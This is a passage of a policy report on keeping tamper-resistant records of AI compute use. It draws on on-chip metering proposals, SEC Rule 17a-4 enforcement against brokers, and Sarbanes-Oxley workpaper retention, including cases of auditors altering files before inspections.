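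*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents and times a prototype of this kind for logging decisions about whether to allow requests to an AI model. The prototype groups records into batches, signs a summary of each batch and links each summary to the previous one by its hash. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, sealing a batch of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds. Reading one counter on each of the customer's 4,096 chips every second would take about 24 seconds to produce that many records, so hashing would hardly slow a provider down.

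In the main test, the prototype handled about 240 requests a second when it saved each record to disk before confirming it, and about 27,000 when it did not wait for the disk. A provider with thousands of readings a second would have to save them in batches. A crash could then destroy the last few seconds of readings, which would be a trivial loss for a record of chip hours.

The prototype has the same weakness as Rule 17a-4. Beshane notes that an operator could leave records out before sealing a batch, or keep two different chains and show them to different people. Keeping two chains fails if those people compare their latest hashes or an outside witness holds them. Omitted records are harder to catch, though the prototype gives each caller a signed receipt that the caller can later use to demand the matching record. The signature shows which key signed a statement, but not whether the statement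 was true.

A hash chain alone would not satisfy Rule 17a-4. It is a more elaborate form of the fingerprint that the SEC rejected in 2003, and a regulator holding the hash could tell that a file had changed but not necessarily what it used to contain. The two approaches work well together, because Rule 17a-4 makes the firm keep the original and a hash lodged outside the firm lets an outsider check that the file the firm produces is the original.

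### Metering and signing on the chip

The remaining problem is that an entry can be false when it is first recorded. Proposals for on-chip metering, which follow three main designs, would address this by having the AI chip count its own operations and sign the count before the provider's software can alter it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

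The cheapest design would adapt the performance counters built into chips such as Nvidia's H100. But chip designers meant these counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) can access them. Ansari considers this the weakest design against someone determined to cheat, and suggests it for near-term domestic regulation, where providers cooperate.

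Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, with both inside a sealed enclosure. The processor would monitor all instructions and data going in and out, and count operations without double-counting. If someone broke the seal, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. One enclosure is easier to harden than a whole chip surface, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the design would slow the chip down. Ansari favors this design for checking compliance with international agreements.

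The most intrusive design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and it shuts off part of the chip when the allowance runs out, unless an authority has issued a new signed license. At up to 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one is exposed on the chip's surface. The design is mainly a way to switch chips off, which is much more than a record-keeping rule needs.

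Signing is further along than metering. Nvidia already fuses secret keys into the H100 during manufacture, and the chip can produce signed reports on its own state. Ansari thinks such commercial features could be extended in the near term, but that versions able to withstand a national government still require research. Ansari also found that the secure mode on existing AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, which rules out frontier training. Attackers have repeatedly broken Intel's comparable technology for ordinary processors.

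Signatures are harder to rely on when records must be kept for years. If cryptographers abandon a signing method that Nvidia has built into the hardware, the only remedy may be to replace the chips. An investigator who checks a signature seven years later also has to know whether anyone has stolen the key since.

If such a meter worked, a provider could no longer report 40 chip hours for a chip whose signed readings showed 4,000. If each reading also had a serial number, a missing one would leave a visible gap. The meter would not identify the customer or show what the job was for, and the provider would still have to store the signed readings somewhere safe. The meter also could not reveal a chip that the regulator did not know about. Detecting such chips would require a chip registry, which Ansari rates as feasible in the near term.

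Older chips would stay outside the system for years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread. If companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the meantime, a regulator could compare a provider's compute records with the data center's metered electricity use. The comparison would be rough, because power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. But if an independent utility reads the meter, the provider does not produce both records.

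## What has enforcement of Rule 17a-4 punished?

The largest penalties under Rule 17a-4 have been for messages that never reached a firm's storage system because staff sent them from personal phones. Firms have paid far less for deleting records too early or storing them where somebody could have altered them, although the rule's safeguards mostly protect records already in storage.

| Failure | Firm, conduct and year of the case | Penalty | How it came to light |
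|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong storage | Twelve firms kept records outside WORM storage (2016) | $14.4 million in total, to FINRA | FINRA's announcement does not say |
| Deletion | JPMorgan's brokerage arm erased about 47 million messages (2023) | $4 million, to the SEC | The bank noticed about four months later |
| Never captured | JPMorgan's brokerage arm failed to keep staff's texts, WhatsApp messages and personal emails about business (2021) | $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the futures regulator | SEC investigation |
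| Never captured | Perella Weinberg and two related firms, for similar conduct (2023) | $2.5 million, to the SEC | The firms reported themselves |
| Never captured | Twenty-six brokers and investment advisers, for similar conduct (August 2024) | Over $390 million in total, to the SEC | The SEC's sweep of the industry |

### Records in the wrong kind of storage

FINRA announced the twelve fines on 21 December 2016, according to Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *FINRA Sanctions 12 Firms for Failing to Protect Records from Alteration* (2017). FINRA found that the firms, including Wells Fargo Advisors, LPL Financial and PNC Capital Markets, had kept electronic records outside WORM storage, in most cases for a long time. The failures affected millions of records at each firm and hundreds of millions at some. LPL paid $750,000 and PNC paid $500,000.

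FINRA justified the fines partly by the growing threat from hackers, and did not report that anyone had altered a record. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Fines Firms for WORM Problems* explains that the SEC had also worried about the brokers themselves, some of whom changed or destroyed order tickets to hide fraud.

The absence of known tampering is a weak defence because, in an editable system with no reliable log, a forged order ticket looks the same as a genuine one. FINRA might have found nothing even if staff had altered thousands. Three of the twelve firms had also failed to keep some required records at all. All twelve settled without admitting or denying the charges.

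This failure is the easiest for an examiner to find, because it is visible in how the firm set up its storage. The examiner does not need to suspect fraud or know what the records should contain.

### A missing retention code

In June 2019, during a project to clean up old data, JPMorgan staff erased about 47 million emails and other messages from some 8,700 mailboxes. The messages dated from 1 January to 23 April 2018, and many were business records that Rule 17a-4 required the firm to keep, according to the *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* entry in NYU SEED, a New York University database of SEC cases.

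The staff believed they could not do permanent damage. The bank's archiving company had stated in writing that the emails carried a code that would preserve them for 36 months, but, as JD Supra explains, the code was missing from part of the archive. The bank should have kept the business records among those emails for at least another 18 months.

JPMorgan discovered the deletion in October 2019 and told the SEC in January 2020, The TRADE reported. The bank could not produce documents that regulators had requested in eight SEC investigations and four by other agencies, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges*. Its $4 million penalty was less than nine cents per deleted message.

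The archiving company's mistake did not excuse the bank. In 2003, the SEC recommended that any record without a retention period be stored permanently by default. Under that default, the missing code would have left the bank with too many emails instead of too few. A rule for compute logs could make the default compulsory and require providers to try deleting a few sample records each year to check that the system blocks the deletion.

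Often nobody notices that records have been deleted or misplaced until someone asks for them. In the 2000s the SEC brought cases against firms, including Morgan Stanley and Banc of America Securities, that failed to produce email during its investigations or handed it over late.

### Messages that never reached the archive

A broker must keep communications about its business whatever device its staff use. The SEC stated in 2001 that whether a message must be kept depends on its content and audience. If two bankers discuss a deal on WhatsApp, the firm has to keep the conversation, but its archive normally copies only company email and approved messaging services. The industry calls business messages sent outside those systems "off-channel".

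The first big case was JPMorgan's in December 2021. Its employees had discussed business with each other and with outsiders by personal text message, WhatsApp and private email. The bank admitted to what the SEC called widespread and longstanding failures, paid the SEC $125 million and had to hire an independent compliance consultant, according to NYU SEED. The missing messages dated from January 2018 to November 2020, NBC Chicago reported. The bank paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, according to The Wealth Advisor's *JPMorgan Mistakenly Deleted 47 Million Records, SEC Alleges*.

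JPMorgan paid the SEC about 31 times as much for failing to capture messages as for deleting 47 million that it had captured. The difference probably reflects the firm's behaviour more than the value of the lost evidence, because the deletion was a single accident and the uncaptured messaging went on for almost three years.

The SEC then pursued the rest of the industry in a sweep, bringing similar cases against many firms at once. It announced settlements in waves until September 2024 and reached a final round in January 2025, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Apex Clearing Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on one of the settlements.

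Published totals for the sweep differ by a factor of two. The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), which reproduces an SEC release from April 2026. Fiscal year 2022 began in October 2021, so the count should include the JPMorgan settlement. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* puts penalties from the SEC and FINRA at over $1.1 billion, but it probably counts only part of the sweep. Totals that include CFTC penalties are higher. JPMorgan's settlement, for example, is $200 million with the CFTC's penalty and $125 million without it. For SEC penalties alone, $2.3 billion is the best figure.

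The number of firms is harder to establish because one action can cover several. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* reports that the SEC brought nine actions in January 2025, and the Fifth Circuit counted twelve firms in that round. The 95 actions therefore probably involved more than 95 firms. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Working to Modify Firms' SEC Texting Settlements* (2025) gives a lower figure of 77 firms for 2021 through 2024. Subtracting the nine January 2025 actions from the SEC's count leaves 86 actions for those years, which is hard to reconcile with 77 firms unless that figure covers only some kinds of firm.

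Not all of the $2.3 billion was for breaches of Rule 17a-4. The sweep also led to penalties for investment advisers, which have a separate record-keeping rule, and for Kroll, a credit rating agency. Only three of the twelve firms in the January 2025 round were broker-dealers.

### Settlements the SEC would not reopen

Many of the settlements before 2025 also ordered firms to carry out "undertakings", which are extra steps that securities law does not otherwise require. Such an order also disqualifies a broker from FINRA membership, which it needs to operate. The broker must then apply to FINRA to stay in the industry and, if FINRA approves, accept closer and more expensive supervision.

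The January 2025 settlements did not order firms to comply with the undertakings, so those brokers avoided the extra supervision. Sixteen firms that had settled earlier asked the SEC to change their terms to match, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Denies Motions Challenging Settlement Terms for Off-Channel Communications* (2025). The SEC refused in April 2025 by two votes to one. The majority wrote that only compelling or extraordinary circumstances justify changing a settlement, and that "settlor's remorse" does not qualify. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, arguing that the SEC had not explained why it treated similar firms so differently.

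The SEC also denied similar requests from Perella Weinberg and Kroll, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Denies Requests to Modify More Texting Settlements* (2025). FINRA, which had no say in the settlements, offered to work with the SEC on easing their consequences for FINRA membership.

Apex Clearing, a broker that had settled in August 2024, challenged the refusal in court, arguing that an agency must treat like cases alike. The Fifth Circuit ruled against it on 25 August 2026. The court agreed that the January firms had received much lighter terms, but held that the SEC may settle similar cases differently and that Apex had accepted its own terms voluntarily.

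### Did the missing messages matter?

By the time of that ruling, the SEC had publicly disowned the sweep while still holding firms to the settlements. In its April 2026 release, it wrote that the off-channel cases and two smaller groups of cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and had done nothing to protect investors. It called them a misreading of securities law and a misuse of its resources. Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chairman in 2025, had already complained that record-keeping cases used resources out of proportion to any harm. His predecessor, Gary Gensler, had defended the crackdown in October 2024, arguing that records help firms control their own risks. He added that convenience did not explain all of the off-channel messaging, according to ThinkAdvisor's *6 Must-Know Tips for Compliant Texting* (2025).

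Direct harm to investors is a poor test for a record-keeping rule. A missing message deprives investigators of evidence, and nobody can judge how much that matters without reading the message. The SEC recognized this in its 2023 order against JPMorgan, which described the effect of the deleted emails on a dozen investigations as "unknown – and unknowable". The test would also make the 2016 fines for storage violations harder to justify, since FINRA identified no investor who had lost money from the violations.

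The SEC's suggestion that the cases misread the law is also open to doubt. The firms in the sweep settled, so judges had little chance to test the reading the cases relied on. But at least one defendant contested an off-channel charge, and the charge survived a motion to dismiss, according to Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025). That ruling only allows the case to continue, but it suggests that the reading was at least arguable.

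Critics have a stronger case against the SEC's treatment of firms that had tried to comply. In 2024 the SEC found that Qatalyst, an investment bank, had broken the record-keeping rules despite its compliance efforts, because it had not monitored staff closely enough. The SEC's order did not explain what more Qatalyst should have done, according to Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024). The trade body SIFMA objects that this is strict liability, under which a firm can be held liable however hard it tried to comply, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. No firm can read every message on every employee's private phone, and most employees would object if it tried.

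Supporters of the sweep can reply that it made firms take the problem seriously. Some reported themselves, and Perella Weinberg's penalty of $2.5 million, against a sweep average of about $24 million per action, gave other firms a reason to come forward. The self-reporting is stronger evidence that managers feared the SEC than that staff stopped using WhatsApp, which is hard to measure because the archive can't show how many messages are missing from it.

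### Plans to narrow the rule

Rule 17a-4 covers communications relating to a broker's "business as such", and much of the argument is over what that phrase means. It has been in the rule since 1961, and the SEC has never defined it. According to Sidley, the SEC's spring 2026 agenda includes a proposal to amend this part of the rule and another for investment advisers. The SEC labelled both "deregulatory".

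The SEC planned to publish the two proposals in October 2026, and the one for brokers might remove the phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Neither appears to have come out by early December, so the old wording still applies. FINRA was still fining firms over texting in October 2025, though less often than before.

Industry groups want to reduce what firms must keep and for how long. SIFMA's *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) asks the SEC to narrow the range of electronic messages covered. It would also cut the retention period for investment advisers from five years to three, the same as for brokers, because some firms are both and must follow two sets of rules. *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), from the investment funds' trade body, ICI, calls the penalties on asset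 managers "vastly disproportionate" and asks the SEC to update the advisers' rule.

Narrowing the rule could be sensible if it excuses messages about lunch or a late train. But a definition based on content leaves employees to decide whether each message belongs in the archive, and an employee who is breaking the law has an obvious reason to leave out the messages that show it.

### Were the penalties large enough to deter?

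In 2023, the SEC penalized JPMorgan over electronic communications for the third time, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Penalizes JPMorgan for Deleting Electronic Communications*. This case does not show that the larger, $125 million penalty failed, because the bank deleted the emails in 2019, two years before it paid that penalty.

The earlier, smaller penalties probably failed to deter violations. Bankers were texting about business in 2018, after the email cases of the 2000s and just over a year after FINRA's storage fines. Those fines averaged $1.2 million per firm, which would hardly make a large bank change how its staff talk to clients. Even $200 million is small for a bank that earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

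The sixteen firms that went back to the SEC asked it to change their undertakings. This suggests that years of closer supervision were themselves a serious burden, although the firms may also have thought they had little chance of recovering their fines. A regulator of compute providers could learn from this, since the threat of more frequent inspections might worry a very rich company more than a fine.

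Fines are also a weak way to make firms keep incriminating records. Suppose a text message would prove a fraud that cost investors $500 million. A firm that expects to pay about $24 million for failing to keep the message is better off without it. The fine may still persuade honest firms to buy better archiving software.

California's vetoed bill would have created an even weaker incentive. Its maximum penalty for a first failure to check a customer was $50,000, less than 1/400 of the average penalty in the SEC's sweep.

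The SEC's change of policy also makes deterrence harder. A firm deciding today whether to capture its staff's texts has to guess how the SEC will treat missing texts several years from now. It has seen the agency collect $2.3 billion for failures to keep them and then describe the effort as a mistake. A compute provider would face the same uncertainty if its duties depended heavily on one administration's priorities.

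### Jobs that never enter the log

For compute providers, the equivalent of an off-channel text is a chip or a job that never enters the log. This could easily happen without dishonesty. If the billing system creates the log, the company's own training runs may be missing because nobody sends an invoice for them. Engineers may log in to a machine directly to test it, bypassing the software that assigns and records jobs. A new cluster may run for weeks before anyone connects it to the record-keeping system. WORM storage and hash chains would not prevent any of these omissions.

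A regulator of AI compute could detect missing records much more easily than the SEC can. Nobody knows how many business texts a bank's staff should have sent in a month, so an examiner cannot tell from the archive alone that some are missing. But a compute provider has a countable number of chips. If its log must account for all 24 hours of each chip's day, including idle time and repairs, an examiner can check the total.

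In the hash-chain example, the log for 4 March shows 96,000 chip hours instead of the full 98,304 because 96 of the customer's chips were out of service. If the provider logs only working chips, an examiner can't tell from the log whether those 96 chips were broken or running a job that was left out. If the provider must also log chips that are idle or under repair, every day's entries have to add up to 98,304. To hide a job on those 96 chips, the provider would have to enter 2,304 hours of repairs that never happened, and an examiner could check that entry against maintenance records and power readings.

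The sum works only for chips the examiner knows about, so the regulator would also need a separate count, such as a chip registry or the manufacturers' sales records.

The trouble over "business as such" is also a warning against defining what belongs in the log by a job's purpose. A rule that covered only "frontier training" would leave the provider to judge the purpose of each job, the log field it knows least about. Covering every hour on every AI chip above a stated performance would avoid that judgment.

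## Why must auditors keep their workpapers for seven years?

An auditor who destroys workpapers can go to prison, a harsher penalty than the fine a broker usually pays for losing records. Congress created the prison penalty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron.

### Shredding at Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company in Houston, had hidden debts and inflated its profits in accounts that Andersen approved. On 16 October 2001 it announced a charge of about $1 billion against its earnings, and the SEC asked it for documents the next day. Andersen had a copy of the request by 19 October. Four days later David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, told his team to follow the firm's document policy, which called for a single central file containing only what supported the audit. Staff then destroyed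 large quantities of paper and electronic documents. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC subpoenaed Andersen.

The law at the time made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone else to destroy documents needed in an official proceeding, but it did not clearly cover people who shredded their own papers. Prosecutors therefore charged Andersen with persuading its employees to do so, and a jury convicted the firm in June 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge had let jurors convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong, or that it had any particular proceeding in mind. The Court did not decide whether the shredding was innocent. By then, Andersen had lost almost all its staff, and it had not audited public companies since 2002.

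### Two new crimes

Congress changed the law long before that appeal ended. Section 802 of the Act added two crimes to title 18 of the U.S. Code. The SEC's *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (2003) summarizes both. Under section 1519, anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record, document or "tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The section covers people who shred their own papers, even before an investigation has started, if they had one in mind.

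Section 1520 applies only to the audits of public companies. It requires accountants to keep their workpapers for five years and requires the SEC to write more detailed rules. Anyone who knowingly and willfully breaks the five-year requirement or the SEC's rules faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the auditor meant to obstruct anyone. Neither section punishes accidents such as JPMorgan's deletion of 47 million messages.

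Section 1519 extends well beyond auditors, but the Supreme Court limited its reach in *Yates v. United States* (2015). John Yates, a commercial fisherman in the Gulf of Mexico, had his crew throw undersized red grouper overboard after an officer told him to bring them to port. A jury convicted him under Section 1519 on the theory that a fish is a "tangible object." The Court reversed the conviction, five to four. Four of the five justices in the majority read "tangible object" to mean one used to record or preserve information, and the fifth agreed with the result on narrower grounds.

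Section 1519 therefore still covers logs and the hard drives that hold them. A compute provider that falsified its usage logs to mislead a federal investigation could already face prosecution, even though no rule requires it to keep those logs. Destroying the AI chips themselves would be a harder case, since they mainly process information rather than store it. Section 1519 also does not stop a provider from deleting logs on a routine schedule before it expects any investigation, so preventing that requires a retention rule.

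### From five years to seven

Congress wrote two different retention periods into the same Act, and they covered many of the same papers. Section 802 set a period of five years. Section 103 required the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that inspects auditors of public companies and sets standards for them, to make auditors keep their papers for at least seven.

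Senator Patrick Leahy gave the Senate a reason for the five-year figure. He said that the SEC should require auditors to keep records for as long as effective enforcement needed, and that most of the relevant laws had a five-year limitation period. The seven-year figure is harder to explain. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) describes seven years as the minimum that the Act permits, but gives no reason why Congress chose it.

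The SEC at first followed section 802, proposing a five-year period in *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews* (November 2002) and asking whether to extend it to seven. Until then, auditing standards had set no definite period. The SEC believed that many firms kept current clients' files for five years or more, but that some threw them away sooner if the client left. Investigators would particularly want the file of a client that left after a dispute about its accounts.

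In January 2003 the SEC adopted a seven-year retention period in Rule 2-06, mainly so that auditors would not have to follow two periods for overlapping papers. This added less than two years to the proposed five, because the SEC also moved the start of the period. If an auditor finished checking a company's 2002 accounts on 14 March 2003, the five years under the proposal would have started at the end of 2003, and the firm could have destroyed the file on 1 January 2009. Under the final rule, the seven years started when the audit ended, so the firm had to keep the file until 14 March 2010, a little over 14 months longer.

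Seven years is two years longer than a five-year limitation period, but the SEC did not give that as its reason for choosing the number. The history is thus weak support for copying the number into a rule on compute records, as California's vetoed bill might appear to do. Leahy's method of finding out how long a regulator has to bring a case, then keeping the evidence at least that long, is more useful.

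The PCAOB cannot shorten the period for workpapers on its own, because the seven-year minimum is in the statute. It has more freedom over records of a firm's general quality control system. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) voted to cut the retention period for these records from seven years to five, subject to SEC approval, as part of a package meant to reduce compliance costs.

### Objections on cost

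PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, were among those who told the SEC in 2002 that a seven-year rule would raise audit costs without a matching benefit. The SEC replied that most firms would keep everything for seven years anyway, because that was simpler than keeping some records for five years and others for seven. Lynette Downing of the accounting firm HLB Tautges Redpath argued that a five-year rule would have cost more, since firms would have had to process their records under two different periods.

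The volume of records was a bigger concern for firms. PwC put its existing document retention costs at about $4.5 million and expected them to double if it had to keep all the financial data it "received" from clients. BDO Seidman expected to spend $1 million initially and up to $1 million a year after that. It also predicted that lawsuits would raise the cost of audits by at least 5% and perhaps as much as 20%. The SEC called the lawsuit prediction speculative and added that one purpose of the law was to make investigations easier.

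The SEC estimated that the rule would add 15,000 hours of work, or $1.65 million in costs, across about 850 firms. Several commenters thought this was too low. The SEC kept its estimate and narrowed the rule instead, which probably reduced the firms' work.

### What goes in the file

The current Rule 2-06, in eCFR's *Retention of audit and review records*, covers workpapers and other documents that form the basis of the audit. It also covers memos, emails and other records created, sent or received in connection with the audit, if they contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. The firm must keep these records whether they support the auditor's final conclusions or contain significant information inconsistent with them.

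Suppose a junior auditor writes a memo arguing that a client has counted $40 million of next year's sales in this year's accounts. The partner consults the firm's national office, decides that the client is right and signs the audit report. The firm must keep the memo, the national office's advice and the record of how the partner settled the question. Seven years later, an investigator could learn that someone had raised the problem and why the partner rejected it.

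Under the older auditing standards, firms only had to keep records that supported their reports. The national association of state accountancy boards said that staff lawyers who worked with the boards had often complained of receiving only those records. The SEC therefore proposed that auditors also keep anything that might "cast doubt" on their conclusions.

Accounting firms objected strongly to that phrase. Ernst & Young feared having to keep every typing or addition error and every passing difference of opinion. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell warned that auditors might stop asking legitimate questions. The SEC dropped the phrase and limited the requirement to information about a "significant matter". The test of significance is objective and based on what a reasonable investor might consider important, so the decision is not left to the auditor.

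Auditors can therefore discard superseded drafts, notes of preliminary thinking, copies with corrected typing errors, duplicates and voicemail messages. But they must keep any of these that contain information on a significant matter that is inconsistent with the final conclusions. In the example, the firm could delete an early draft of the junior auditor's memo if the final version made the same argument, but not if the draft contained a damaging figure that the final version left out.

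The SEC also answered PwC's fear about client data. An auditor may look through a company's entire accounting database, and the SEC did not believe Congress wanted the audit firm to copy it all. The SEC also did not require the company to keep everything the auditor had looked at, after companies and auditors replied that nobody could track which documents those were.

The audit file therefore identifies much of the evidence without containing it. The current standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, gives the example of an auditor who tests every 40th sales invoice, starting with number 452. The auditor need only record the journal, the starting number and the interval. An investigator can work out which invoices the auditor saw but may have to get them from the company, and Rule 2-06 does not require the company to keep them. A compute provider's file would have the same weakness if it cited meter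 readings that the provider had since deleted.

### Work that nobody wrote down

Rule 2-06 requires auditors to keep the records they create, but it does not require them to create any. If the junior auditor had mentioned the $40 million only in conversation, there would have been no record to keep. The PCAOB's standard does require auditors to document what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand the work from the file, and to see who did it, who reviewed it and when.

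The standard also requires auditors to document disagreements about significant matters, including how the team resolved them. A team member who still disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. Auditors must also identify all the significant findings in a separate document, so that a reviewer does not have to search thousands of pages for them.

In 2003 the PCAOB proposed a tougher rule, borrowed from California law, under which inspectors would presume that an auditor had not done any work that the file did not show. Commenters worried that courts would adopt the presumption in lawsuits, and the PCAOB removed it. But an auditor whose file has a gap must still produce persuasive evidence of the work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

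### Fourteen days to close the file

The seven years under the PCAOB's standard start on the report release date, when the auditor allows the company to use the audit report. By then, the auditor must have finished all testing and supervisors must have finished their reviews. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file. After that deadline, nobody may delete or discard anything from it. Staff may add documents, but each addition must show the date it was added, who prepared it and why it was added.

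If a firm releases its audit report on 1 March 2027, it must close the file by 15 March 2027 and keep it until 1 March 2034. The firm can still add a memo in June 2027 to explain a test from January, but a reader will see that it was written five months after the test. The PCAOB regards such additions as weaker evidence because memories fade and staff leave.

Until recently, firms had 45 days to assemble their audit files. The PCAOB adopted the shorter limit in May 2024, and the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) gives the PCAOB's reasons. Electronic files take less time to assemble than paper ones did. A shorter period also gives auditors less opportunity to alter papers improperly and lets PCAOB inspectors start sooner.

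Most commenters supported the change, including the Center for Audit Quality (2023), which asked for enough time to prepare. Critics said that two weeks left no room for a computer failure and that smaller firms might lack the technology. Two investor groups wanted the limit cut to two days, which the PCAOB thought too short because an ordinary technical fault could put a firm in breach.

The new 14-day limit applies in stages. Firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 companies in 2024 must meet it for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. All other firms must meet it for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so they will first face it in early 2027 for clients that use the calendar year.

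The PCAOB's standard lets firms keep the file on paper or in electronic form. Unlike Rule 17a-4, it does not require WORM storage or an automatic log of every change, so it relies on people to meet the deadline and date their additions honestly.

### Papers altered before an inspection

The first well-known case under section 1519 shows how easily an auditor can get around such a system. Thomas Trauger, a partner at Ernst & Young in San Francisco, led the audit of NextCard, which issued credit cards over the internet. In October 2001, during a regulator's examination of its banking subsidiary, NextCard announced that the bank was seriously short of capital. NextCard's shares then lost about 80% of their value.

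The SEC alleged in *Former Ernst & Young Audit Partner Arrested for Obstruction Charges* (2003) that Trauger worried regulators would examine his audit, so in November he and colleagues rewrote the finished workpapers to make his conclusions look better supported. The agency also alleged that a senior manager, Oliver Flanagan, set back his computer's clock at Trauger's request so that the new files would carry dates from early 2001, and that Trauger told him to delete documents and emails that contradicted the new versions. According to an FBI affidavit quoted by CFO, Trauger wanted the audit to look "right on the mark" so that no lawyer could second-guess it.

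Ernst & Young already had rules similar to those the PCAOB later adopted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* describes a policy of keeping workpapers for six years and archiving electronic files about a month after an audit ended. Any later additions had to be on paper and show their true date. The policy failed because Trauger's team could still open and change the electronic files.

Trauger altered the papers before Congress passed section 1519, so the charge under that section concerned his sworn testimony to the SEC in April 2003, when he concealed the changes. He pleaded guilty in October 2004 and faced up to 20 years in prison. The court sentenced him to 12 months in prison, a $5,000 fine and two years of supervised release, according to LawFuel's *One of the First Sentences Under Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005), which reproduces the prosecutors' announcement. Flanagan pleaded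 guilty to obstructing the bank examination.

In April 2016 the PCAOB's staff issued an alert reminding auditors that altering files for an inspection breaks its rules (Whitehouse, 2016). Later that year the PCAOB brought a case against Deloitte's Brazilian firm. Before a 2012 inspection, a senior partner had told junior staff to alter workpapers from the 2010 audit of an airline to hide known failings. When the PCAOB began to investigate, several partners lied under oath, according to the PCAOB (2016).

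The firm admitted that it had failed to cooperate and paid $8 million, then the PCAOB's largest penalty, according to Davis Polk's *PCAOB Enforcement Milestone* (2016). The PCAOB also punished 12 former partners and other officials, barring or suspending all but one, The Irish Times reported. In March 2017, it barred two more people (PCAOB, 2017). It barred one for five years, with a $35,000 fine, for agreeing to the plan to keep misleading investigators, and the other permanently for refusing to testify.

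Similar cases have continued at smaller firms. In February 2025 the PCAOB (2025) permanently barred Heber Maughan, an audit partner who had given inspectors altered papers for five audits during inspections in 2020 and 2023. When investigators followed up, he gave them the same five sets and altered papers from three more audits. He had backdated some sign-offs and made some changes more than two years after he should have closed the files. The PCAOB fined him $10,000 instead of $75,000 because of his finances. He neither admitted nor denied the findings.

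The managing partner and colleagues at Hay & Watson, a Vancouver firm, altered and backdated papers from a 2019 audit shortly before an inspection, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions Canadian firm over noncooperation with inspections*. Another firm, SKP, had no policy on whether staff could change a file after the deadline or on keeping records for seven years, according to Compliance Chief 360's *PCAOB Hits Audit Partner with Record $150,000 Penalty*. In July 2026 the PCAOB sanctioned BDO's Brazilian firm partly for failing to archive audit files, as King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Brazilian Audit Firm for Audit Failures and Quality Control Violations* (2026) reports.

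That order followed a long lull in enforcement. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 audit cases before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and only five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research (2026). The 21 July 2026 order against a Hong Kong firm was its first since January (Ho, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of audit failure, so they probably reflect a change in the PCAOB's priorities more than any improvement in how auditors treat their files.

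In most of these cases the auditors kept their files but improved them before an inspection. A retention period doesn't prevent that. A fixed closing date helps because any undisclosed change after it breaks the rules, whatever the motive, but it is hard to prove when somebody made the change. If a firm had to send the PCAOB a hash of each file on its closing date, setting back a computer's clock would not hide a later change.

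The penalties also differ from those for brokers. In the texting cases, banks and their shareholders paid most of the money, while auditors who alter workpapers can lose their careers and occasionally go to prison. The personal risk is probably a stronger deterrent for someone deciding whether to alter a file, although nobody knows how many altered files have passed inspection unnoticed.

### Reasons and dissent

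Auditors have to record whether anyone at their firm thought a decision was a mistake, because an audit is largely a matter of judgment and the final report shows only the outcome. A broker's blotter records a purchase without recording any such doubts about it.

A regulator would also want records of some of a compute provider's judgments. Take the customer who rented 4,096 chips for seven weeks while using two other providers. Suppose one employee suspects that all three are serving a single training run large enough to report, but a manager accepts the customer's explanation that the jobs are unrelated. The log of chip hours would be accurate but would not record this exchange. Under a rule modelled on the audit standard, the provider would have to keep the employee's warning and the manager's reasons, and close the file within two weeks of the decision, so that the manager could not quietly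 add a better explanation if the training run were discovered later.

A rule on recording employees' objections would be harder to enforce than one on chip hours, because objections, unlike chip hours, don't have to add up to a known total. The SEC asked in its 2002 proposal whether auditors would avoid the requirement by talking instead of writing, and employees at a compute provider would have the same temptation.

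## What is the Consolidated Audit Trail, and why was its retention cut from six years to three?

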